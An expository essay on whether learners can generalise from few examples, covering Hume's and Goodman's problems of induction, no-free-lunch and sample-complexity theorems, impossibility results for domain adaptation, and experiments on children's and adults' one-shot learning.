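# Whether a Learner Can Generalise Beyond Its Data: The Limits of One-Shot and Few-Shot Learning

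## Why examples alone never settle the next case (1739 to 1955)

One-shot learning means learning a new category, rule or task from a single example, and few-shot learning means learning it from a handful. Psychologists study both in people, who are often good at them, and computer scientists have spent decades trying to build machines that can do the same. The hard part for any learner, whether a person or a program, is generalisation, which means using the examples it has met to make predictions about cases it has not. Philosophers have argued about this step for longer, as the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in 1739 and Nelson Goodman made harder in 1955.

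### One animal, one word

A traveller is walking with a stranger whose language she does not speak. An animal of a kind she has never seen crosses the path, and the stranger points at it and says "mirrok". Several rules for the word fit what has just happened:

| Rule: "mirrok" applies to... | This animal, now | Another of its species, tomorrow | A dog, tomorrow | A boulder, today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
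| this one animal (it is a name) | yes | no | no | no |
| every animal of this species | yes | yes | no | no |
| four-legged things | yes | yes | yes | no |
| things seen today | yes | no | no | yes |

Each row is a hypothesis, a candidate rule that assigns an answer to every possible case. All four rows have the same answer for the example, so the example excludes none of them. Other candidates also fit, because each of the three further cases in the table can be a yes or a no, which makes eight possible patterns of answers, all compatible with the example. With twenty further cases there are more than a million patterns, and for any one of those cases exactly half the patterns have a yes.

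The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known case of this kind in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The word might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to attached rabbit parts, and the speaker would say it on the same occasions. More pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage. A linguist who settles on "rabbit" assumes that the speaker, like her, has a short word for rabbits and none for their stages.

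The traveller will probably settle on the species. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some hypotheses over others before it sees the examples, and it is called a prior when written as probabilities. Psychologists have proposed several such biases in children, including the assumption that a new word refers to a whole object and not to its parts (*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The traveller also brings background data, meaning everything she met before this example, such as other animals, other words and other people pointing. Her one-shot learning draws on both the bias and the data. Any case of fast learning therefore raises the question of what information the learner had besides the few examples.

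A learner can guess correctly and still have the wrong rule. Suppose the species is the only four-legged thing in the valley. A learner who chose "this species" and a learner who chose "four-legged things" will agree about everything they meet there, so both will get full marks on any test in the valley. They will disagree about the first cow they meet on a farm over the hill. When different hypotheses fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, the problem is usually called underspecification. The move to the farm is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a learner trained on and those it then gets. Robust generalisation is correct prediction despite such a shift, and on hard cases too.

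### Hume's circle

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise of Human Nature*, asked what carries the mind from cases it has observed to one it has not. A shorter version followed in 1748, when Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, used bread as the example. Bread of a certain look has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf of that look to nourish them. Hume had no quarrel with eating the loaf. He wanted to know what reasoning leads from the old loaves to the new one, and he argued that there is none:

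1. The statement about past loaves does not contain the statement about the next one. To get from one to the other, a reasoner needs a principle of uniformity: unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and the course of nature stays the same.
2. Support for that principle could come from pure reasoning, as in mathematics, or from experience.
3. Pure reasoning proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction. There is no contradiction in a change in the course of nature. Something could fall from the clouds that looks like snow and tastes of salt.
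4. Every argument from experience already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. To support the principle that way is, in Hume's words, "going in a circle".
5. So nothing supports the principle, and no chain of reasoning joins the past loaves to the next.

The principle's past success cannot justify relying on it tomorrow, because extending that record to the future already assumes the principle. The same problem faces the modern suggestion that a learner gets its bias from earlier problems or from evolution. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make this point with a toy model in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. In an unlimited population of creatures, each is born with a fixed rule that gives one of nineteen answers to each of nineteen inputs. Every day brings one input, and creatures with the wrong answer die. After three days, every survivor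 has the right answer to the inputs so far. If the population began with all possible rules in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen will correctly answer a new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection does better only if the right sort of rule was more common at the start. Learning or evolution can sharpen a bias, but neither can produce one from a starting point that has none.

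Hume also argued that if reasoning produced these inferences, they would be as good after one instance as after a hundred identical ones. Yet although eggs look alike, people form a firm expectation of how they will taste only after a long run of uniform trials. Hume's other example is a child who avoids every candle after feeling the pain of a candle flame. Hume attributed such inferences to custom, a habit built by repetition, which explains the eggs better than the candle. Inductive bias accounts for both cases. One burn is enough for a child who already leans strongly towards "flames hurt" over "that flame hurt", while the person eating eggs has no such leaning and needs more trials.

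Scholars still disagree about what Hume meant to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reports that Don Garrett and David Owen read his argument as a psychological claim that reasoning does not produce inductive inferences, while most readers have taken it to show that these inferences lack justification. Philosophers have also tried to answer the argument. Some argue from pure reason that the conclusion of such an inference is at least probable, some defend an argument from experience, and others settle for a weaker kind of justification. They disagree about whether people are entitled to expect the next loaf to nourish them, but agree that the loaves eaten so far do not logically guarantee it.

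### Goodman's "grue"

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that granting Hume the principle of uniformity is still not enough to yield a prediction. His argument uses the word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines relative to some future time *t*. An object is grue if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue, so an emerald can be grue without changing colour.

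Every emerald examined so far is green and, because *t* has not arrived, also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit every observation so far. They differ only about emeralds first examined after *t*, which should be green under the first rule and blue under the second. The principle of uniformity does not help a learner choose between them. It requires new emeralds to resemble old ones but does not specify in what respect, and emeralds that are all grue would also be uniform. A learner needs to know which regularities to extend to new cases, or "project", in Goodman's word. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, considers this more disturbing than Hume's problem, because people might have to live without a justification for their expectations, but here they cannot even explain the assumptions they plainly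 use.

An obvious objection is that "grue", unlike "green", has a date in its definition. Goodman answered by defining a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need the date to define "green", as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen". Appealing to simplicity meets the same difficulty, since how simple a rule looks depends on the language it is written in. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) contains the fair reply that people who choose basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. But knowing which concepts fit the world requires knowing something about the world that the emeralds examined before *t* do not reveal.

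The riddle also arises without odd colour words. Ebtekar and colleagues give a numerical version, in arithmetic that wraps round after 18 as a clock's does after 12. An unknown function takes the value 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. Almost everyone guesses the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gives 0 at 0. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits just as well, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, but it gives 9 at 0. In total 19<sup>16</sup> functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and they divide evenly among the nineteen possible values at 0. The first rule belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines in this arithmetic, but that is no reason to prefer it, because the second belongs to a family of the same size, the functions of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*. The second family seems contrived only to someone who already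 prefers straight lines.

Goodman's solution was that people project "green" because they have projected it, or words for the same things, many times before. He called such a word better entrenched. Entrenchment describes the bias and traces it to past practice, and Goodman thought nobody could ask for more. Few philosophers have been satisfied with this, and Scorzato reports that after seventy years no solution is widely accepted. He proposes judging a theory's simplicity together with its list of things that people can measure directly. Anyone can define a quantity Ξ that shortens a whole theory to "Ξ = 0", but nobody can measure Ξ as an ordinary reading with a margin of error, so the short version is not equivalent to the long one. The proposal is meant to describe how scientists choose theories, and it does not guarantee that their choices will keep succeeding.

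Neural networks make the riddle a practical problem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects it with adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. The features responsible are called "non-robust", and people cannot make sense of them. If such a feature agrees with an ordinary one, such as shape, on every training picture, the two are related as grue and green are before *t*, and the pictures do not determine which one the network should project.

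### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of machine learning often move from Hume to the failings of current systems in a sentence or two. That move involves three separate claims, which need different kinds of support.

The logical claim is that data alone never entail a prediction. To show this, it is enough to describe a possible world with the same data in which the prediction is false, such as one where the sun has risen every day so far but does not rise tomorrow. No experiment can support or refute the claim, and it holds for infants, statisticians and the largest neural networks alike. A prediction follows only when someone adds a premise to the data, for instance that "mirrok" names a species.

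Two learners with different priors can still disagree after seeing the same data. Bayes' rule, P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*), turns the prior probability of a hypothesis *h* into its probability given the data *d*. Suppose the traveller's prior is 60% for the species, 20% for a name, 15% for four-legged things and 5% for things seen today. The animal crossed the path by chance and fits all four rules, so the example is equally probable under each and her percentages do not change. (They would change if she also assumed that the stranger had picked the animal as a good illustration.) Later that day a second animal of the same species appears, and the stranger says "mirrok" again. This rules out the name, and the species rises to 75%. A companion who saw all this but started with 60% for four-legged things, 20% for a name, 15% for things seen today and 5% for the species ends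 with 75% for four-legged things. Neither has made a mistake, and seeing more animals of this species will not bring them closer to agreement, but learning whether the stranger also calls a dog "mirrok" would.

Claims of this kind need a stated prior and a calculation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare the prior to the axioms of a deductive system and the resulting probabilities to its theorems. Similarly, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that many standard learning methods take both data and a model that represents a bias, and that such methods can be justified relative to that model. The calculation does not show whether the prior or model suits the world.

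The claim that today's learners fail outside their training data is empirical, so it needs a named system, a named shift and a measurement. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five leading language models of early 2026 the same 80 programming problems in common and in very rare programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in Befunge-98, the most tractable rare language, was 11.2%. This is good evidence because the problems were the same, although a rare language may be harder to write in as well as less familiar, and the gap of 89 points could reflect both effects. Other shifts lower scores much less. The models in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) learned to write programs from training sets of different kinds. Those with the most diverse training solved about 19% of problems at the first attempt whether or not the test matched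 their training. A group that trained on a limited range of program behaviours scored 13.1% both inside and outside that range. However, another group started at 18.8% and lost more than 30% of its performance on programs with an unfamiliar structure. These figures describe particular models at a particular date, and better models can change them without affecting the logical claim.

The claims are easily merged, as in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024), by Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues. They write that statistical systems struggle beyond their training distribution, whereas people generalise from a few examples with the help of strong priors. Soon afterwards they cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical descendant of Hume's argument, as showing that such systems do equally well when averaged over all possible distributions, assuming no prior knowledge. But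 that average covers people too, and a working network, like a person, always starts with a bias, so the theorem cannot explain why one does better than the other.

Examples never entail the answer to a new case, but this does not imply that a learner will get the case wrong. Every Python problem those models solved was also a new case, and nothing in their training data entailed the right answer. Predicting failure in Befunge-98 requires a further premise, that the particular learner's inductive bias favours the wrong hypotheses for that kind of case, and only a test of that learner can establish it.

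## What was proved about learning without assumptions (1980 to 2010)

### Mitchell's unbiased learner

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed that a learner with no inductive bias can only repeat the examples it has already had. His technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, describes a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its examples and prefers none of them. This learner classifies a case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree about it, and they never agree about a new case.

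The proof is a count, and a small case contains all of it. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone trying to predict whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from three features: it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. A hypothesis marks each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 hypotheses. Suppose the learner has tasted five kinds. Each tasting excludes half of the hypotheses that were left, so their number falls from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and then 8. These eight agree about the five familiar bowls and have every possible combination of answers for the other three, here A, B and C:

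| Remaining hypothesis | Bowl A | Bowl B | Bowl C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tasty | tasty | tasty |
| 2 | tasty | tasty | not |
| 3 | tasty | not | tasty |
| 4 | tasty | not | not |
| 5 | not | tasty | tasty |
| 6 | not | tasty | not |
| 7 | not | not | tasty |
| 8 | not | not | not |

Every column has four of each answer because, for any untasted bowl, say A, each remaining hypothesis has a partner that differs from it only about A. Both fit the five tastings, since A was not among them, so the hypotheses split evenly on A. The same pairing works for any number of features and examples. With twenty features there are 1,048,576 kinds of bowl, and a learner who had tasted all but one of them would still have two hypotheses left, one for each answer.

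A learner can ignore the tie and guess. Suppose it guesses that A and B are tasty and C is not. It is right about all three bowls under one of the eight hypotheses, wrong about one bowl under three, wrong about two bowls under three, and wrong about all three under one. Any other guess gives the same counts, however the learner arrived at it. Mitchell concluded that a useful learner needs a bias. He suggested several sources for one, including knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the examples came from, and earlier learning.

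### Schaffer and Wolpert

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, turned the count into a general law: if a learner does better than chance in some situations, it does worse than chance by the same total amount in others. The best-known version is by the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert, whose results are now called the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their error outside the training set. In the simplest case, there is a finite set of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a learner sees the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. Its error on the rest, averaged over every possible labelling with equal weight, is exactly one half for every learner and every size of training set.

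The proof uses the fact that giving every labelling equal weight is the same as labelling each input by a fair coin toss. The labels in the training set then carry no information about the labels outside it, so any prediction about an unseen input is wrong half the time.

The result depends on leaving training inputs out of the average, because a learner that memorised them would otherwise beat one that did not. If the training set contained half of all inputs, the memoriser's error over all inputs would average one quarter. The result also depends on counting every mistake equally. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that some learners have an advantage under other measures, such as squared error. If the labels are 0 and 1, always answering "one half" gives a squared error of 0.25 on a coin toss, while answering 0 or 1 gives 0.5 on average.

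Wolpert applied his theorem to cross-validation, a routine way of choosing between learning methods by holding back part of the data and picking the method that makes the fewest errors on it. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that makes the most. The theorem implies that the two procedures have the same average error on unseen data when every possible labelling counts equally.

Critics soon attacked the equal weighting. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) accepts Schaffer's law but argues that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Anyone who gives all 256 hypotheses about oats equal weight has already assumed that no number of tastings will give them any information about the next kind of bowl. Learning is impossible in such a world, so all learners tie. Wolpert replied that people who use a learning method must show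 that the real distribution of problems suits it. He added that all learners also tie when we average over all possible weightings, and not just over labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only makes the uniform assumption again, now about weightings, and that Wolpert still has not justified it.

I think the critics are right that the tie does not show how methods compare in practice, and Wolpert wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming it did.

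The two sides also agree that real problems are not uniformly random, but they disagree on Hume's question of whether anyone can establish this without relying on past experience.

A weaker result, which needs no weighting, is that for every learner whose output depends on the data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Whatever a learner guesses about bowls A, B and C, it is wrong about all three under one of the eight hypotheses, and a second learner that always guessed according to that hypothesis would be right.

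Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results of this kind for learners that watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next digit. A learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any method succeeds on a countable set of sequences, meaning one whose members could all appear in a numbered list, and fails on an uncountable set, which is too large for such a list. After the last mistake, the sequence follows the method's own predictions, so the digits up to that point determine the rest, and there are only countably many finite openings. Each method also has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite digit and succeeds only where the first method fails. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proof that for any learning machine there is another that learns everything the first does and one more regularity, so some machines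 are strictly better than others but none is best.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a learner does start by assuming that the true rule is on a finite list of hypotheses, called its hypothesis class, and that its examples are random draws from the same distribution as the later cases. Its sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence.

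If a single rival to the true rule is wrong in 10% of cases, it fits one random example with probability 0.9 and *n* random examples with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. That probability is 10.9% for 21 examples and 9.8% for 22, so excluding this rival with 90% confidence takes 22 random examples.

With more rivals the argument has three steps:

1. A hypothesis that is wrong in at least a fraction ε of cases survives *n* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is no more than *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>.
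2. The chance that at least one such hypothesis survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For a class of |*H*| hypotheses this is at most |*H*| × *e*<sup>−ε*n*</sup>.
3. To keep that total below δ, the risk the learner will accept, it is enough to have *n* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε examples.

The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. Using the slightly sharper (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, the numbers of examples that suffice to exclude every rival that is wrong in at least 10% of cases, with 90% confidence, are:

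| Rivals | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 153 |

The true rule may not be on the list. The learner can then choose the hypothesis with the fewest errors on its examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the chosen hypothesis's expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis on the list by at most √(ln |*H*| / (2*n*)). For a million hypotheses and a thousand examples, the gap is at most 8.3 percentage points. The guarantee is only relative to the list, and even the best hypothesis there may be poor.

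By the same arithmetic, a rival that is wrong in 10% of cases survives one random example 90% of the time. One example can exclude a rival with 90% confidence only if the rival is wrong in at least 90% of cases. With yes-or-no labels, two rivals that are both wrong that often must agree with each other in at least 80% of cases, so the class contains little more than the truth and something close to its opposite. Labels with more possible values can exclude more hypotheses at once, but a yes-or-no label divides any list into only two groups, so picking out one of the 256 hypotheses about oats takes at least eight tastings.

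Many useful classes are infinite, such as the rules "tasty if cooler than *t* degrees" for every possible *t*. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the count as the measure of size. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The temperature rules have dimension 1 because they can label any single bowl either way, but no such rule labels a bowl at 60 degrees tasty and one at 40 degrees not tasty. The class of all 256 hypotheses about the eight kinds of bowl has dimension 8. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 100 measurements with a cutoff have dimension 101.

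A large VC dimension makes many examples necessary, because the class contains a copy of the oats problem. Suppose a class can label *d* inputs in every possible way, and that one of these inputs is common while the other *d* − 1 equally share a total probability of 4ε. In *n* random examples the learner meets, on average, at most 4ε*n* of the rare inputs. If *n* is at most (*d* − 1) / 8ε, then on average at least half of the rare inputs are still new to it, and these have a total probability of at least 2ε. Nothing in the class connects their labels to those of the other inputs, so for some labelling the learner gets about half of them wrong and has an expected error of at least ε. With 100 measurements and a target of 5% error, 250 examples are therefore not enough for some distributions, whatever method the learner uses. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for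 every rule in the class.

This number is a worst case for a learner that assumes only that the rule belongs to the class. Easier distributions, or a prior that favours some rules within the class, can reduce it a great deal. This matters for deep neural networks because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, they can represent almost any continuous function, and that class is far too large to be their bias. Much of the bias appears to come from the training procedure, which tends to settle on solutions that are simple in certain respects.

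### When the later cases come from somewhere else

These guarantees all require that later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what a learner can still guarantee when they do not. Their learner gets labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled ones from a target distribution, and the test is its error on the target. A spam filter is in this position if its makers have sorted email from some users but only unsorted email from the person it will serve. The paper considers three assumptions that might connect source and target:

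- **Covariate shift:** a given case has the same probability of each label in both distributions. Only the mix of cases changes.
- **Similar inputs:** the two distributions give nearly equal probability to every region where two hypotheses in the class could disagree.
- **A shared good rule:** some hypothesis in the class has a low error on both source and target.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good rule are together enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift, the assumption researchers made most often, cannot replace either one.

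A ruler with marks from 1 to 1,000 illustrates their first construction. The learner trains on odd-numbered marks, all labelled 0, and is tested on even-numbered marks. It can choose only cutoff rules, which label everything below some point 1 and everything else 0. The inputs are very similar, since the shares of odd and even marks in any stretch of the ruler differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Covariate shift also holds, because no mark is in both groups and so none changes its label. But the even marks could all be 0 or all be 1, and the learner would get the same labelled and unlabelled data either way. Whatever it predicts for the even marks, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Extra training data does not help, because even the labels of every odd mark would not reveal the labels of the even ones. The construction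 lacks a shared good rule, since no cutoff fits both groups if the even marks are all 1.

The other construction keeps the assumption that one rule does well on both source and target, but drops the assumption that their inputs are similar. Suppose the inputs are scores from 0 to 100, and the source examples are spread evenly across that range. Their labels are "yes" except between 97 and 99, where they are "no". The target cases all have scores above 99, and none coincides with a source example. If the target cases are all "yes", the rule "always yes" is wrong for 2% of the source and none of the target. If they are all "no", the rule "yes below 97, no above" is wrong for 1% of the source and none of the target. A good shared rule exists either way, but the learner cannot tell from the data which case it is in.

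A popular remedy, giving more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target, also fails in this example. The examples above 99 get the most weight, so the learner answers "yes" for the target cases, which is always right in the first world and always wrong in the second. A learner that ignores the target and fits the source will choose "yes below 97" and get the opposite results, so neither method is better in general.

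These theorems make precise the claim that a learner cannot robustly generalise. For every learner and every sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies the stated assumptions but gives the learner at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time. The result assumes that the learner has no labelled examples from the target. It rules out a guarantee of success under those assumptions, but does not predict that a given system will fail under a given shift. Ben-David and colleagues remark that adaptation clearly works in practice for people, animals and machines. They infer that some relation between the two distributions must be responsible, and that the task for theory is to identify it.

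The error that a shift between source and target data can add depends on quantities that more source data does not change. In a Columbia University lecture, Tian (2024) gives an upper bound on the target error of a rule learned from the source. The bound has four terms: the lowest target error of any rule in the class, a sampling term that grows with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of source examples, a term for how much the labels differ, and a term for how much the inputs differ. Only the sampling term shrinks as the training set grows. Unlabelled target data can help under stronger assumptions. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings where a learner with plenty of unlabelled target data needs only the usual number of labelled source examples, but the total amount of data required still grows without limit as the number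 of possible inputs grows.

A single labelled target example can sometimes give a learner information that no amount of source data could. In the ruler problem, one labelled even mark would be enough to label the rest of the even marks, provided the learner already knew that they all have the same label.

### One example and a prior

Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a similar point in reply to the no-free-lunch theorems, that many standard methods work from a model as well as from data. Empirical risk minimisation needs a hypothesis class, and a Bayesian method needs a prior. With more data, the expected error of empirical risk minimisation approaches that of the best hypothesis in the class it is given. By the same mathematics, the expected error of choosing the hypothesis with the *most* training errors approaches that of the worst. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. If it chooses between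 100 methods using 10,000 examples, half of them held back for the comparison, its expected error is at most 2.1 percentage points above that of the best method trained on the other half.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that these guarantees are compatible with Wolpert's tie because, under equal weighting, the best and worst hypotheses in a class both have an error of about one half, if the class is small enough for the guarantees to be informative. The guarantees still hold, but a learner that approaches the best hypothesis does about as well as guessing. The guarantees also count errors on all inputs, while Wolpert counts only those outside the training set, but this difference is often too small to explain the compatibility. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that the two measures differ by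 less than about one in a million. They also concede that a user needs some reason for choosing one model over another, and that the search for a reason leads back to the ordinary problem of induction.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, puts less weight on the tie than many of his readers have. He writes that the theorems do not advocate the uniform distribution but use it as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and that what matters is how well a learner is "aligned" with the problems it meets. But he insists that knowing real problems are not uniform does not, by itself, show which learner suits them. Scientists trust cross-validation, for example, but nobody has written down the prior that would justify it. He also objects to guarantees that hold the true rule fixed and average over possible data sets, because a scientist knows the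 data and not the rule. He therefore disagrees with Sterkenburg and Grünwald about how much such guarantees are worth, but all three agree that any learner working from data alone must have a bias.

The theorems do not rule out learning from one example. Suppose someone knows that temperature alone decides whether oats are tasty, but does not know in which direction. Only two of the 256 hypotheses remain, "hot is tasty" and "cold is tasty". They disagree about every bowl, as learning from one random example requires, so a single tasting settles all eight kinds of bowl. Picking one hypothesis out of 256 takes eight yes-or-no answers, of which prior knowledge supplied seven and the tasting one. Without that prior knowledge, one tasting leaves 128 hypotheses, which split 64 to 64 on every other kind of bowl.

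The same learner does badly if its prior is wrong. If only smell matters, it will be just as certain after one tasting, and wrong about four of the other seven kinds of bowl. One example cannot reveal the mistake. Suppose a more cautious learner gives 90% probability to the two temperature rules, 45% each, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all 256 hypotheses. After tasting one hot bowl and finding it tasty, it is 95% confident about every other kind of bowl. But its probability that temperature decides is still 90%, because a tasty hot bowl was equally likely whether or not temperature mattered. It needs a second bowl to begin testing that assumption. If that bowl turns out as the temperature rule predicts, the probability rises to about 95%.

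## How well people learn from one example (1978 to 2025)

### One hearing of a new word

Young children who learn a word from one hearing already know a good deal beforehand. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, two American psychologists, published the best-known demonstration of this in 1978. They used the word "chromium" for olive, a colour that nursery-school children had no name for. A teacher asked each child to fetch the chromium tray and not the other one, which she described by its ordinary colour name. A child who knew that name could work out which tray to bring, and also that "chromium" was a colour word.

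Carey and Bartlett called this fast mapping, which *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* describes as a process in which a child correctly identifies what a new word refers to and learns part of its meaning. The children still remembered something about the meaning more than a week later, according to *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds* (Spiegel and Halberda, 2011). Markson and Bloom found in 1997 that children could remember a new word for a month after one exposure.

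Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, taught toddlers eight new words, each for a new object shown among familiar ones. The toddlers were excellent at picking the object that went with each new word, but five minutes later they were very poor at remembering which word went with which object. A toddler who knows the names of the familiar objects can pick the new one by elimination without remembering the word, so a correct initial choice is weak evidence of learning.

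Children remember new words better when an adult gives them more than a single bare exposure. *Mine, Mine, Mine*, a study of children's memory for new words, reviews earlier experiments in which two-year-olds remembered four words at better than chance if someone named the objects outright after the child had chosen them. Three-year-olds remembered words for up to a week if the experimenters repeated the word or made the object stand out.

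### How far a new word extends

A child who remembers a word must still decide which other things it applies to. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name, and asked which other objects had the same name. The children mostly accepted objects of the same shape, even if they differed in size or material. Psychologists call this preference the shape bias.

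At least part of the shape bias comes from background data. In 2002 Smith and colleagues reported teaching 17-month-olds names for four made-up categories, each with its own shape, over seven weeks. At the end these toddlers extended new names by shape, and outside the laboratory they were learning object names faster than untrained toddlers. The groups were small, but the result fits Mitchell's suggestion that a learner can get its bias from earlier learning.

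The shape of one example isn't enough to determine what a new word means. Someone who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep" might take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum gave adults and preschool children either one or three examples of a new word, then asked them to pick out other things with the same name. After one Dalmatian, people often included other dogs. After three, they mostly chose only Dalmatians. They can't have narrowed the meaning just by ruling out the others, because Dalmatians are also dogs and animals, so all three meanings still fit.

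Xu and Tenenbaum explained it by the size principle: if a teacher draws examples at random from the category, a small category makes any particular example more probable than a large one does. Tenenbaum had earlier illustrated the idea with a number game. A teacher has in mind a rule about the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and gives examples that fit it. The rule might be "multiples of ten", which covers 10 numbers, or "even numbers", which covers 50. The first example is 60. Its probability is 1/10 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second, so it favours the first by 5 to 1. For several independent draws these probabilities multiply:

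| Examples so far | Probability under "multiples of ten" | Probability under "even numbers" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/10 | 1/50 | 5 to 1 |
| 60, 80 | 1/100 | 1/2,500 | 25 to 1 |
| 60, 80, 10 | 1/1,000 | 1/125,000 | 125 to 1 |
| 60, 80, 10, 30 | 1/10,000 | 1/6,250,000 | 625 to 1 |

In general, *n* examples favour a rule that covers *a* numbers over one that covers *b* numbers by (*b*/*a*)<sup>*n*</sup> to 1, if both rules fit all the examples. A learner who thought the two rules equally likely at the start would give 42 a 17% chance of fitting after one example and less than 0.2% after four.

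The calculation assumes that the teacher chose the examples from the category. If numbers came up at random between 1 and 100 and the teacher only announced whether each one fitted, 60 would not change the odds, as the traveller's chance sightings did not help her choose between the species and four-legged things. Xu and Tenenbaum tested the assumption in a separate experiment. Learners applied the word narrowly when the teacher chose all three examples, but more widely when they chose the second and third themselves.

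The size principle also depends on the prior. The smallest rule that fits the four numbers is "60, 80, 10 or 30 and nothing else", and it makes the examples 39 times as probable as "multiples of ten" does. A learner who settles on multiples of ten must have thought that rule more than 39 times as likely as the smaller one beforehand. Xu and Tenenbaum's model got its candidate categories from adults' judgements of how similar the objects were, so it started with categories such as dogs and Dalmatians and only had to choose among them.

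Spencer and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect disappeared when the examples appeared one at a time. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 people and reproduced both sets of results. They concluded in 2018 that the order of the trials explained the disagreement, and that the effect survives when examples appear one at a time.

### New objects and new faces

Adults also learn unfamiliar shapes quickly, including handwritten characters from alphabets they cannot read. In *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, Lee and DiCarlo measured the whole course of learning for solid objects, using 64 pairs of new computer-generated objects. On each trial, a person saw one object from a pair for a fifth of a second, at a random size, position and angle and against a random background. The person then pressed one of two keys and found out whether the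 choice was right. Seventy people took part, with 50 sessions of 100 trials for each pair.

The first answer could only be a guess. On the second trial, after one example, people were right 65% of the time. They needed about four examples to reach 75%, and they reached 87% on the hundredth trial. The pairs differed greatly in difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest tenth averaged about 65%, and the trend suggested that people might never learn these pairs perfectly.

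In a second experiment, people practised on one image of each object and then saw altered versions of it. They did almost perfectly when Lee and DiCarlo moved the object, turned it within the plane of the picture, or changed the background or contrast. Results were more mixed for other changes, such as turning the object in depth or deleting some of its pixels. Lee and DiCarlo used trials that repeated the original images to correct the scores for lapses of attention and memory, so the scores measure generalisation alone.

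A single view of an object cannot show that it will look the same against another background. People must already know this, and a comparison with computer models supports the idea that such knowledge explains much of how well they learn from one example. Each of Lee and DiCarlo's 1,932 models used a fixed neural network, already trained to classify a large collection of photographs, and learned only a simple final step to choose between the keys. All of them did worse than people over the first five trials, although many matched or beat the human average by the end. The choice of network and layer explained 99.4% of the differences in how closely the models' learning resembled human learning, and the choice among seven rules for updating the final step explained 0.1%. The seven rules were fairly similar, so a very different one might have mattered more.

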